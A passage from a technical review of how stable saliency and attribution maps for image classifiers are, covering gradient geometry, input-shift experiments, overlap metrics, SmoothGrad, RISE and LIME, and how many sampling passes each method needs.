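A small change to the input can change a gradient map without changing the prediction, partly because of the geometry of the network's output. The gradient is perpendicular to the output's contour lines, along which the output is constant. Where a contour bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction but not the output. Anani and colleagues cite several later papers on maps that change while predictions stay the same, including *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019).

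A smooth version of "take the larger of two pixels" shows the effect:

f(x₁, x₂) = (1/β) × ln(e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂))

The contours bend more sharply as β increases. With β = 100, the inputs (0.50, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.50) give the same output, but their gradients are (0.88, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.88). With β = 5, the gradients are (0.525, 0.475) and (0.475, 0.525). A top-1 rule switches from x₁ to x₂ in both cases. A fixed cut-off of 0.4 switches only when β = 100, because when β = 5 it labels both pixels important for both inputs.

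More generally, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, determines how fast the gradient can change. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) quotes a bound from earlier work: if two inputs are at most a distance r apart, their gradients differ by at most roughly r times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero inside each linear piece and the gradient jumps at the boundaries, as the previous section described. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore ran their search with a smooth approximation to the ReLUs, and the images they found also disrupted the original network's maps.

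They also argued that images with more pixels are more vulnerable. For a single smooth unit, f = g(w·x), a small change δ alters every gradient score by the relative amount

(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, then w·δ = ε × Σ|wᵢ|. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical size is only ε × √(Σwᵢ²). The first can be up to √d times the second, where d is the number of pixel values, so random noise can greatly understate the worst case. The limit √d is about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which fits the finding that CIFAR-10 maps were more stable.

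However, the single-unit model can't explain a change in the ranking. In that model, changing the input multiplies every score by the same factor, so the top K pixels stay the same, and a pixel's label could change only under a fixed cut-off on the raw scores. For the ranking to change, the network needs at least two units with different weights, whose contributions to the gradient grow or shrink by different factors.

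In the single-unit model, the input change that most disturbs the map is also the one that most changes the output. In deeper networks, the two directions differ. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and described them as orthogonal. A search can therefore find a change that disturbs the map but has little effect on the prediction. The researchers concluded that the attribution methods were working correctly, since the network's slopes differ between the original and changed images.

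### Shifting the input and correcting the network

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, designed an experiment in which the network could not be responsible for the difference. They trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel value and made a second network whose first-layer biases cancel this shift m exactly:

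w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The two networks differ only in these biases, and they give the same output and gradient for every digit. Any difference between their maps must come from the attribution method.

Input gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, gave different maps. Suppose two pixels both have a slope of 2 and values of 0.9 and 0.1. Their scores are 1.8 and 0.2. After the shift, the values are −0.1 and −0.9 and the scores are −0.2 and −1.8, so the top-1 pixel by absolute score changes from the first to the second. LRP maps changed too, because LRP also uses the input values directly.

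For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the baseline. The maps differed with a baseline of all zeros, which is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. When Kindermans and colleagues used the darkest value in each dataset as the baseline, the maps matched. When they then replaced the uniform shift with a checkerboard pattern, the maps differed even with that baseline, and the checkerboard was visible in them.

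If the user shifts the baseline together with the data, Integrated Gradients produces the same maps for any shift, including the checkerboard, because x − x′ stays the same and the second network's gradients along the path equal the first's. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it may seem. It shows how much the maps depend on specifying the baseline, rather than how they respond to small changes in an image. This matters in practice because image software often subtracts an average colour before running the network, which makes a baseline of zeros a mid-toned image rather than a black one. Kindermans and colleagues compared heat maps without reporting overlaps, so the number of labels that would flip is unknown.

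### Random noise and maximum sensitivity

An optimized change shows how bad the disagreement can get, while random noise is closer to what a camera sensor does to an image. A common summary is maximum sensitivity, the largest distance between the original map and the map of any image within a radius r:

SENSmax = max ‖map(x + δ) − map(x)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ < r

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, estimated it for seven methods by drawing changes at random and keeping the largest distance. They used two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and random samples of 50 photographs, with r = 0.2. The table gives their averages.

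| Method | Maximum sensitivity | Relative to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.168 | 100% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.116 | 69% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.041 | 24% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.021 | 13% |
| Occlusion | 0.014 | 8% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 8% |
| RISE | 0.002 | 1% |

Contrastive excitation backpropagation passes positive contributions back to a middle layer and subtracts a map for "not this class". Like Grad-CAM, it works on a coarse grid. Occlusion and RISE use the network's outputs, which vary continuously, rather than its gradients. Li and colleagues add that both methods already alter the image heavily, so a little extra noise may have little effect. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly change even when the network's weights are random, so its low value is not a reason to prefer it.

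In a pilot test on five images, Li and colleagues found that the ranking also changed as the noise level r increased, and that RISE and contrastive excitation backpropagation were the most stable under strong noise. They recommend measuring stability at the noise level expected in use.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a maximum sensitivity of 1.45 for the gradient and 1.20 for Integrated Gradients, against about 0.73 for SmoothGrad, the subject of the next section. The gradient and Integrated Gradients are in the same order as in Li and colleagues' comparison, but the values are on a different scale, so only the order is comparable. The average sensitivities were 1.07 for the gradient and 0.95 for Integrated Gradients, so the maxima were only 35% and 27% higher. Such small gaps would be expected if every change in the comparison were random, because random changes in a space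 with many dimensions tend to have similar effects. An optimized change could have a much larger effect, so a low sampled maximum does not show that a method would resist one.

A short distance between two maps also does not guarantee few label flips. RISE gives even an irrelevant pixel a score near the average masked prediction, so its scores may span a narrow range. If they run from 0.50 to 0.54, a shift of 0.002 is 5% of the range, but on a map that runs from 0 to 1 it is 0.2%. A method with low contrast can therefore look more stable than its labels are, unless the comparison first rescales the maps to a common range. Good evidence shows that coarse and output-based maps change less than raw gradients under mild noise, but a figure of 1% for RISE does not mean that RISE has 1% as many flips.

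### Training a network to keep its maps

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by including, among its training images, ones altered to cause mistakes. Levine and colleagues tested on MNIST whether it also stabilizes gradient maps. They searched for changes that disturbed the map while keeping the class, and counted how many of the top quarter of pixels (196 of 784) stayed in the top quarter. They also trained a network for stable maps directly, by adding a penalty to the usual classification loss:

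loss = classification loss + λ × ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²

Here g is the gradient map, x̃ is the image altered to disturb it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

| Training | Top-K overlap under attack | Pixels shared, of 196 | Overlap rescaled for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3% | 112 | 0.43 |
| To resist classification attacks | 58.5% | 115 | 0.45 |
| To keep the map stable | over 80% | over 156 | over 0.73 |
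| (Two unrelated maps) | 25% | 49 | 0 |

Training against classification attacks prevented the loss of about two pixels out of 196. Training on the map itself prevented the loss of more than 40, and accuracy fell only slightly even with a very large λ. This result is consistent with the fact that a network's output can stay steady while its gradient varies. The more stable map is no less faithful than before, since it is the true gradient of the newly trained network.

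The 25% chance level is probably too low, which would inflate the rescaled values for all three networks. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a blank frame, and if every map drew its top quarter of pixels from the central half of the image, two unrelated maps would share 50% of those pixels on average. The rescaled values would then be about 0.15, 0.17 and 0.60. The input changes were also fairly large, with a total length of up to 10 standard deviations of pixel intensity, or 0.36 per pixel if spread evenly. The test of the third network used the same kind of search as its training, so a different search might disturb its maps more.

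Kamath and colleagues found, by contrast, that adversarial training for classification stabilized Integrated Gradients maps on MNIST and three other small datasets. The two groups used different attribution methods, training procedures and limits on how much the input could change, any of which could explain the disagreement. On ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Under random noise, adversarial training lowered a ResNet50's top-1,000 overlap from 38% to 17% for gradient maps and from 26% to 19% for Integrated Gradients, but raised it from 29% to 56% for DeepLIFT. A user who needs stable maps should therefore test them directly instead of relying on a classifier's resistance to attack.

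### When a one-pixel shift counts as a total loss

Top-K overlap can be zero for two maps that a person would call nearly identical. If the important pixels form a vertical line one pixel wide, shifting the line one pixel to the right leaves no overlap. Kamath and colleagues argue that much of the reported fragility consists of small shifts like this, and that under the usual measures random noise can look as damaging as an optimized change.

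Their alternative counts a top pixel as preserved if the other map has a top pixel within w pixels of it, horizontally and vertically. With w = 1, the line in the example scores 100%. They adapt rank correlation similarly, averaging each map over small square windows before ranking the pixels.

On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, setting w = 1 greatly increased the measured overlap. After an input change optimized to lower the scores of the top pixels in Integrated Gradients maps, the plain overlap of the top 100 pixels was near 40%, while the overlap with w = 1 was above 90%.

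But the looser measure gives much higher scores by chance. If 100 top pixels lay at random positions in a 28 × 28 image, the 3 × 3 windows around them would cover about 70% of it, so two unrelated maps would score about 70%. Rescaling both figures for chance gives about 0.3 for the plain overlap and 0.7 for the looser one. Most of the apparent fragility in this case still seems to come from top pixels shifting short distances, although both values may be inflated because the digits are concentrated in the centre.

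The ImageNet results are less reassuring. Kamath and colleagues applied random noise to images and compared the top 1,000 pixels, with w = 3, for an ordinary ResNet50. The last column shows the same measure after they forced the chosen pixels apart, as explained below.

| Method | Plain overlap | Within 3 pixels | Within 3 pixels, spaced selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 38% | 79% | 83% |
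| DeepLIFT | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 71% | 84% |
| LRP | 10% | 25% | 75% |

Windows of 7 × 7 around 1,000 randomly placed pixels would cover about 62% of a 224 × 224 image, so the chance level is about 62%, up from 2% for the plain overlap. After rescaling to correct for chance, Integrated Gradients scores about 0.25 on both measures, so the higher chance level could explain its entire rise from 26% to 71%. The gradient improves only from 0.37 to 0.44. These corrections are probably too harsh, because real top pixels cluster, so their windows overlap more and cover less of the image. LRP's score of 25%, far below 62%, suggests that its top pixels cluster tightly. Maps of unrelated images would again be a fairer baseline, because they include the clustering the method produces.

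Kamath and colleagues also worry that the top pixels can crowd into one part of an object and leave out other important parts, so they space out the selection. They pick the highest-scoring pixel, rule out its neighbours, pick the highest-scoring pixel that remains, and so on. For one photograph of a flower, the plain overlap was 14%. Allowing shifts of two pixels raised it to 40%, and spacing the pixels as well raised it to 95%.

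But requiring space between the selected pixels changes which ones are selected and spreads them out. If no two can lie within three pixels of each other, 1,000 of them take up about a third of a 224 × 224 image even when packed as tightly as possible. Two such selections will often have pixels near each other whatever the maps contain. LRP's increase from 25% to 75% may therefore be due more to the spreading than to any stability in its scores.

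Kamath and colleagues also showed people an image, its map, and the map of a randomly or adversarially changed copy. They report that 70% of answers agreed with the looser measure and 30% with plain top-K overlap. But the 70% includes people who found the two maps different but both relevant to the image, and people who preferred the changed copy's map. The survey suggests that people often still find the changed copy's map reasonable, which is a weaker claim than that the two maps agree.

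The objection clearly doesn't explain all of the measured fragility, since a map that moves from a truck to the cloud above it has shifted much further than three pixels. Optimized changes might also do more damage under the looser measure than these results suggest, because the search tried to reduce the plain overlap. Kamath and colleagues tried optimizing against the looser measure instead, but this produced weaker attacks by both measures, so the true worst case is still unknown.

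The choice of measure should depend on how the labels will be used. A shift of a few pixels doesn't matter if the labels are used to draw a box around an object or to state that the model relied on the left lung, but it might matter if they form a pixel-level mask that another program takes as input.

### Transformers and text

All of these experiments used convolutional networks, except that Kindermans and colleagues used a simpler network, and their numbers may not carry over to other designs. The five ImageNet models in Anani and colleagues' work on guarantees, covered in a later section, include a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

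A pixel's brightness can change by a few levels, but the smallest edit to a language model's input text replaces, adds or removes a whole token. An experimenter can swap a word for a near-synonym, which may change the meaning, or add noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, which gives an input that no text produces. Top-K overlap is also a coarser measure for text, because texts have far fewer tokens than images have pixels. In a sentence of 20 tokens with K = 5, two unrelated maps share 25% of their top five tokens on average, and the overlap falls by 20 percentage points when one shared token drops out of a map's top five and an unshared one replaces it.

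## Averaging maps over noisy or masked copies of the input

A small change to an image can substantially change its gradient map, so SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies. RISE and LIME instead combine results from many copies with random parts covered, because one covered copy gives little information about any single pixel. With all three methods, using more copies reduces the random variation between runs, but the result converges to a map that can differ from the map of the original input.

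### SmoothGrad and its variants

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed these steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n. They suggest a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little visible change in the maps beyond 50 copies.
2. Make a noisy copy of the image by adding independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
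3. Compute the gradient g of the class score at the noisy copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n gradients, and average them:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ g(x + εₖ)

Software typically takes absolute values only after this average. The squared form squares each gradient score before averaging, so negative slopes count as much as positive ones. VarGrad, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed, uses the variance of each pixel's gradient score across the copies:

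VarGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ g(x + εₖ)² − SmoothGrad(x)²

The squared form is therefore the sum of VarGrad and the square of SmoothGrad.

SmoothGrad, its squared form and VarGrad can give the same pixel different scores. If the pixel's slope is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, SmoothGrad gives it a score of 0, while the squared form and VarGrad both give it 1. If the slope is +1 in every copy, SmoothGrad and the squared form give 1 and VarGrad gives 0. In either case, with a cut-off of 0.5, the pixel would count as important under one form and unimportant under another, however many passes the user runs.

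### The map that SmoothGrad converges to

As n grows, SmoothGrad approaches the average gradient over all possible noisy copies. This equals the gradient of a different function:

F(x) = the average of f(x + ε) over the noise ε

F is a noise-smoothed version of the model f. More passes give a more precise map of F, but they don't bring the map closer to the gradient of f.

The network from the section on gradient jumps, f = ReLU(x₁) + 3 × ReLU(x₂ − x₁), shows both the benefit and the drawback of averaging. Its second ReLU switches on when x₂ exceeds x₁. The table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ at two nearly identical inputs, with σ = 0.1 and unlimited passes.

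| | Input (0.500, 0.499) | Input (0.500, 0.501) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | −2, 3 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.49, 1.49 | −0.51, 1.51 |
| Squared form | 2.49, 4.47 | 2.51, 4.53 |
| VarGrad | 2.25, 2.25 | 2.25, 2.25 |

The second ReLU is on in about half of the noisy copies of either input, so the jump almost disappears. A top-1 rule on absolute SmoothGrad scores picks x₂ for both inputs, whereas on the plain gradient it switches from x₁ to x₂. But SmoothGrad gives x₂ three times the score of x₁ at the first input, where a tiny change to x₂ has no effect on the real network. The smoothed model also has a different output there, 0.67 instead of 0.50. Whether the SmoothGrad label is an error depends on whether the user wants to know about this exact input or about its neighbourhood.

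VarGrad gives the two pixels the same score because the slope with respect to each jumps by 3 when the ReLU switches. A top-1 rule's choice would then depend on how the software breaks ties or on sampling error.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, studied the limit with a Taylor series, which describes a function near a point by its derivatives at that point. With one pixel and with M for the gradient, their result for SmoothGrad becomes

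SmoothGrad ≈ M + (σ²/2) × M″ + (σ⁴/8) × M⁗ + ⋯

They concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, because the series contains the original gradient plus higher derivatives and no separate smoothing term. This seems wrong, since the series is the smoothed gradient expanded around one point. If the gradient is M = sin(ωx), each pair of derivatives multiplies M by −ω², and the series adds up to M × exp(−σ²ω²/2). Slow oscillations with σω = 0.2 keep 98% of their height, while fast oscillations with σω = 2 keep only 14%.

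The series also requires the function to have many continuous derivatives, which a ReLU network doesn't. Inside a linear piece, all the higher derivatives are zero, so the series for SmoothGrad would reduce to the gradient. In the two-ReLU example, it would give (1, 0) instead of (−0.49, 1.49). Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, and rely on the ability of such networks to approximate smooth functions. They also note that computing the full series is impractical, so they did not test it experimentally.

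Their conclusion that VarGrad doesn't depend on the gradient is more convincing. Adding 5x₁ to a network's output raises the slope with respect to x₁ by 5 everywhere but doesn't change the slope's variance across noisy copies. VarGrad therefore measures how much a pixel's slope varies near the input rather than its size. A threshold on VarGrad can label a pixel important because its slope is unstable, and it misses any pixel with a large but constant slope.

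SmoothGrad also averages over the network's behaviour on images with pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these samples, and puts this share at about 12.6% in almost every map. A rough calculation gives a similar number. For a black pixel, half of the noisy values fall below black. If pixel values were spread evenly from black to white, noise of 15% of the range would push about 0.8 × 0.15 = 12% of the values out of range. Extra passes can't remove this effect, because every new batch of copies contains the same share of out-of-range values. If the values were clipped, the noise would brighten dark pixels and darken bright ones on average.

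### How fast the random variation shrinks

Averaging does reliably reduce the part of the error that differs from pass to pass. If each pass has noise with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two passes have correlation r, the average of n passes has variance

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The formula comes from summing the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances and dividing by n². If r = 0, the standard deviation is s/√n. If r is positive, it can't fall below s√r, because averaging doesn't remove the error that all passes share.

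In the six-region example, region 3 had a margin of 0.01 and noise of 0.028 in its score. The table shows its flip probability for different numbers of complete runs averaged.

| Runs averaged | 1 | 5 | 25 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (r = 0) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.04 | under 0.001 | 0 |
| r = 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

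If the correlation between passes is r = 0.2, averaging 25 passes reduces variance only about as much as averaging four independent ones, and no number of passes reduces it more than five independent ones would. If the passes share an error, averaging more of them makes the score more stable but doesn't remove that error.

A correlation of 0.5 can easily arise by accident if a program computes the full-image output once and repeats only the covered passes, because half of the variance in each occlusion score is then common to all the scores. With 25 covered passes per region, the flip probability for region 3 falls only from 0.36 to 0.31. Repeating the full-image pass as well would reduce it to 0.04.

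SmoothGrad draws fresh noise for every copy, so the copies' deviations from the map it converges to are independent. The flipped fraction from the earlier section, about 0.8 × s × ρ, therefore falls as 1/√n when n copies are averaged. In the example with exponential scores, noise of 0.02 flipped 5.9% of the pixels at a cut-off of 0.1. Averaging 50 passes would reduce this to about 0.8%, or roughly 420 pixels on a 224 × 224 map. Halving the fraction again would take 200 passes.

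### Averaging before or after thresholding

A user with scores from several passes can average them and apply the threshold once, or apply the threshold to each pass and calculate the share of passes in which a region is important. A majority rule labels the region important if this vote share exceeds 50%. In this invented example with a cut-off of 0.10, the two approaches give each region opposite labels.

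| | Scores in five passes | Average score | Label from the average | Vote share | Label from the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region P | 0.06, 0.07, 0.07, 0.08, 0.42 | 0.14 | important | 20% | not important |
| Region Q | −0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13 | 0.08 | not important | 80% | important |

The two approaches disagree because the scores are skewed. One extreme pass can move the average across the cut-off, but it counts as only one vote. With a fixed cut-off and an odd number of passes, the majority label is the same as the label of the median score, so choosing between the approaches means choosing between the mean and the median. More passes don't resolve the disagreement if the underlying distribution of scores is skewed, because the mean and the median then converge to different values.

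Gradient scores are prone to skew because a ReLU that switches in a few of the copies can produce very large slopes. The mean includes those slopes, which is appropriate if the user wants to know a pixel's average effect near the input. The vote share is better for finding out whether the label is typical, and it also distinguishes a region that passes the cut-off in 13 of 25 copies from one that passes in all 25.

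When the noise is symmetric, averaging the scores first and voting on the labels give the same result as the number of passes grows, but averaging first is more efficient. With 25 independent passes, the majority label for region 3 is wrong with probability 0.08, compared with 0.04 for the label from the averaged score. With normal noise and many passes, the median needs about 57% more passes than the mean to reach the same precision. The advantage of voting is that it protects against outliers.

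Levine and colleagues turned the second approach into a method called Sparsified SmoothGrad. In each pass, it sets the top K% of pixels by score to 1 and the rest to 0, and then it averages these masks across passes. A pixel's final score is therefore the fraction of passes in which it was in the top K%. They designed the method mainly to obtain a guarantee, which a later section covers, but they also tested a relaxed version against attacks. In each pass, that version sets the top 1% of scores to 1 and the bottom 90% to 0, and keeps the scores in between on a continuous scale.

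The test used CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 network, with the same kind of attack and the same top-quarter overlap measure as the MNIST experiment. The relaxed version kept significantly more overlap than ordinary SmoothGrad, and about as much as the squared form with the same number of passes. Limiting outliers can't fully explain these results, because squaring gives extreme slopes more weight. The attack used the gradients of a separately trained network with smooth activations in place of ReLUs, so a search on the actual network might have reduced the overlap further.

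### The choice of noise level

Since σ determines which smoothed model the map describes, changing σ can change labels even with unlimited passes. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured the effect of σ on maps of 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They made SmoothGrad maps with noise of 0.2 and compared each with maps of the same image at 0.1 and 0.3. They used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a "robust" version of each, which adversarial training had made less sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

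The average rank correlation for the robust GoogLeNet was 2.5 times that for the ordinary one. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary network's average was at most 0.4. This is a serious problem for users of ordinary classifiers, because the compared noise levels are all in or near the range people use, and nothing in the image indicates which level is right.

Some of that disagreement may be sampling error rather than an effect of σ. Each map averaged the default 50 copies, so two maps would differ somewhat even at the same noise level. Comparing two maps made at σ = 0.2 with different random seeds would show how much. If their rank correlation were only 0.5, for example, the change in noise level would explain much less of the disagreement.

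Smoothing can also hide differences between networks. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps of the robust one. They measured similarity with SSIM, which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Increasing the number of noisy copies from 0 to 800 raised the average similarity by a factor of up to about 1.4. They warned that users might wrongly conclude that the two networks work alike.

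This increase plausibly occurs because averaging over noise, like adversarial training, gives a function that responds less to small changes in the pixels. The two maps may become more similar because the functions they describe really are more similar. But the warning still applies, because the user has deployed the ordinary network, not its smoothed version.

### Stability against fidelity

The same effect helps anyone who wants a map that doesn't depend on chance details of training. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, analysed this trade-off mathematically and then measured it. Their "stability" is a form of retraining consistency, based on the worst-case change in the map when one training example changes. By "fidelity" they mean closeness to the unsmoothed map, which is narrower than faithfulness because the unsmoothed map may itself poorly reflect what the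 model used.

Their stability theorem gives an upper limit on the stability error of the plain gradient and then shows how smoothing changes that limit:

limit for SmoothGrad = limit for the gradient × (A/σ)^(1/(βc + 1))

Here A depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices, β bounds how fast the slope of the training loss can change, and c sets the learning rate. Doubling the noise halves the limit if βc is close to zero, but lowers it by only 29% if βc = 1. The factor is below 1 only if σ exceeds A, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that very light smoothing helps.

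The fidelity result works in the opposite direction. The distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps is at most

Λ × σ × √m

where m is the number of pixel values and Λ again depends on the weights. The product σ√m is roughly the length of the noise that SmoothGrad adds to the image. For a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.15, it is about 58. The noisy copies are therefore a long way from the original image, and a gradient that holds only in its immediate neighbourhood has little influence on the average.

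Both results are upper bounds, so they alone can't show that the actual errors change in these directions. For ordinary training, the stability theorem also assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLUs. The experiments are therefore the more important evidence.

Retraining a network after every change to one training example would take too much computation, so Ye and Farnia trained two networks on separate parts of the training data and compared their maps for the same test images. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as σ rose, the average distance between the two networks' maps fell, while the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps grew. A smaller distance between the networks' maps doesn't guarantee more stable labels, however. If smoothing halved every score, that distance would also halve, but no label under a top-K or fraction-of-maximum rule would change.

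Their overlap results don't have this weakness, because they use only the order of the scores. The table compares two ResNet50 networks trained on disjoint sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs each. Each smoothed map averages the maps from 100 noisy copies of the input, with noise σ set to 15% of the pixel range. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Method | IoU of the top 500 pixels | After smoothing | SSIM | After smoothing |
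|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.061 | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.227 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.085 | 0.163 | 0.270 | 0.326 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.110 | 0.158 | 0.872 | 0.846 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.127 | 0.221 | 0.874 | 0.886 |

For the input gradient, smoothing raised the number of shared pixels from about 57 to about 109 out of 500. Two unrelated maps would share about 5 by chance, so both figures reflect some real agreement. Even after smoothing, almost four-fifths of the pixels marked important in one network's map were not among those marked important in the other's.

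Grad-CAM has a high SSIM but a low IoU, probably because of the choice of K. ResNet50's last convolutional layer gives a 7 × 7 grid for a standard image, so each cell covers about 1,000 pixels and the top 500 fit inside half of one cell. If the peak moves to the next cell, the top 500 pixels can be completely different even though a mask at 15% of the maximum would hardly change. The low IoU is therefore a reason for caution when using Grad-CAM to mark a single small spot, but it provides little evidence about larger regions.

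Smoothing also helped when the two networks differed in training procedure or architecture. It raised the IoU between the gradient maps of a ResNet50 and a Swin-T (a transformer) from 0.025 to 0.068. Ye and Farnia recommend prioritising fidelity to find out why a model made a particular mistake, and stability to learn about the task itself. This advice is sensible because smoothing could average away the unusual local behaviour that caused the mistake.

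### How many passes are enough

The advice that about 50 copies are enough for SmoothGrad comes from judging maps by eye, and labeling pixels requires more. Bansal and colleagues compared maps from 50 copies with maps from 100 to 800 copies, at a fixed noise level. The average SSIM was 0.64 for GoogLeNet and 0.79 for ResNet-50, but 0.96 and 0.98 for their robust versions. The lowest single-image similarity they highlight for the ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.36. A fixed number of copies therefore suits some networks much better than others, because the error depends on how much the gradient varies between copies.

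A user can estimate that error by dividing the standard deviation of a pixel's score across the copies by √n, which gives the standard error of its average. If the average is less than two standard errors from the threshold, another run could easily give the pixel the other label.

Guaranteeing a small error for every pixel at once takes far more passes. Levine and colleagues calculated a limit on the largest difference between the sampled map and its long-run average, for a map with scores between 0 and 1:

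c = √( ln(2m/(1 − p)) / (2n) )

Here m is the number of pixel values and p is the probability that the limit holds for all of them together. For a standard ImageNet image and p = 95%, 50 copies give c = 0.395, which is too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1. They used 8,192 copies, which reduces c to 0.031. The formula allows for the worst possible distribution of scores, so typical errors are much smaller than c. For a score with a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical error after 50 copies is 0.014.

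RISE maps are harder to stabilize, since every pass masks much of the image. In his master's thesis, *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) ran RISE repeatedly on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 and scored the consistency of the maps from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over eight settings for photographs with one labelled object. The last row gives the average standard deviation between runs of the pointing game result, which counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box around the object.

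| Number of masks | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency between runs | 0.957 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| (1 − consistency) × number of masks | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Spread of pointing-game hits | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The middle row is nearly constant, so the shortfall from perfect consistency is inversely proportional to the number of masks. Independent sampling error would produce this pattern, because its variance falls as 1/n. A user who measures consistency at 250 masks can therefore predict it for 4,000 without running them.

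The last row shows that a high consistency score doesn't guarantee a stable peak. At 100 masks, the maps had a consistency of 0.957, yet the highest pixel often moved into or out of the object's box between runs. The spread was larger for photographs with several objects, at 0.30 with 100 masks and 0.08 with 4,000. When two objects have peaks of similar height, a small sampling error can change which one is higher. A label for a broad region around both peaks would be much more stable.

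Sakowicz found that covering large patches gives maps that settle quickly but are coarse, while covering very small ones gives noisy maps unless RISE uses more than 10,000 masks. Some random masks cover the entire input or none of it, so they give no information about where the important regions are, and Sakowicz's modified version of RISE excludes them. With a 4 × 4 grid and a 10% chance that each cell stays visible, about 18% of the masks cover everything.

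LIME maps also vary considerably between runs. LIME groups pixels into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and estimates a weight for each from random combinations of visible and covered superpixels. When Bansal and colleagues changed only the random seed, the average SSIM between maps was 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50. With robust versions of these networks, it rose only to 0.71 and 0.67. They suggest that adversarial training protects against small changes to many pixels but not against the removal of whole superpixels.

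A simplified calculation shows which LIME labels are most likely to flip. Suppose each superpixel is visible with probability ½, and the network's output varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 for reasons the weights don't capture. With N random copies, every weight has a standard error of about 2 × 0.1/√N, whatever its size. For N = 1,000 this is 0.0063, which is 3% of a weight of 0.20 but 63% of a weight of 0.01. Small weights therefore vary most relative to their size, and a cut-off near zero would produce many flips. A higher cut-off would avoid most of them if few weights lie close to it.

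Averages over a dataset can hide this variation. For ResNet-50, the average localization error of LIME maps, which measures how badly they locate the main object, was 0.30. Changing the seed made the error for a single image vary with a standard deviation of 0.16. These changes largely cancel over 1,735 images, so a benchmark score can be nearly the same for every seed.

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of passes. A SmoothGrad map from 50 copies takes 50 forward and backward passes through the network, and one from 8,192 copies takes 164 times as many. Sakowicz copied his settings from the original RISE experiments, which used 4,000 masks per map for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. He ran his test three times on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, so the ResNet50 RISE maps alone needed 1.2 billion passes.

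Occlusion needs fewer passes if the user repeats only those that affect uncertain labels. In the six-region example, reducing the flip probability of region 3 below 1% takes 44 independent runs. Repeating all seven outputs each time would take 308 passes. Doing one complete run and then repeating only the full image and the versions with region 3 or region 4 covered would take 136, and would leave the other four labels almost as certain as before. SmoothGrad and RISE can't save passes this way, because every pass contributes to the score of every pixel.

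## Repeating the pass with dropout and retraining the model

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles vary the network while keeping the input fixed, so each pass gives a different map. The spread of a region's scores across these maps shows how much its label depends on one particular set of weights. SmoothGrad, RISE and LIME instead change the input to a fixed network.

### How one input gets many maps

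Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. Software normally switches it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass uses a random subset of the units. A variant called DropConnect removes random weights instead of units. A Laplace approximation draws all the weights from a normal distribution centred on the trained values. An ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, trained separately from different random starting weights. It needs a full training run for each map, while dropout needs only another pass.

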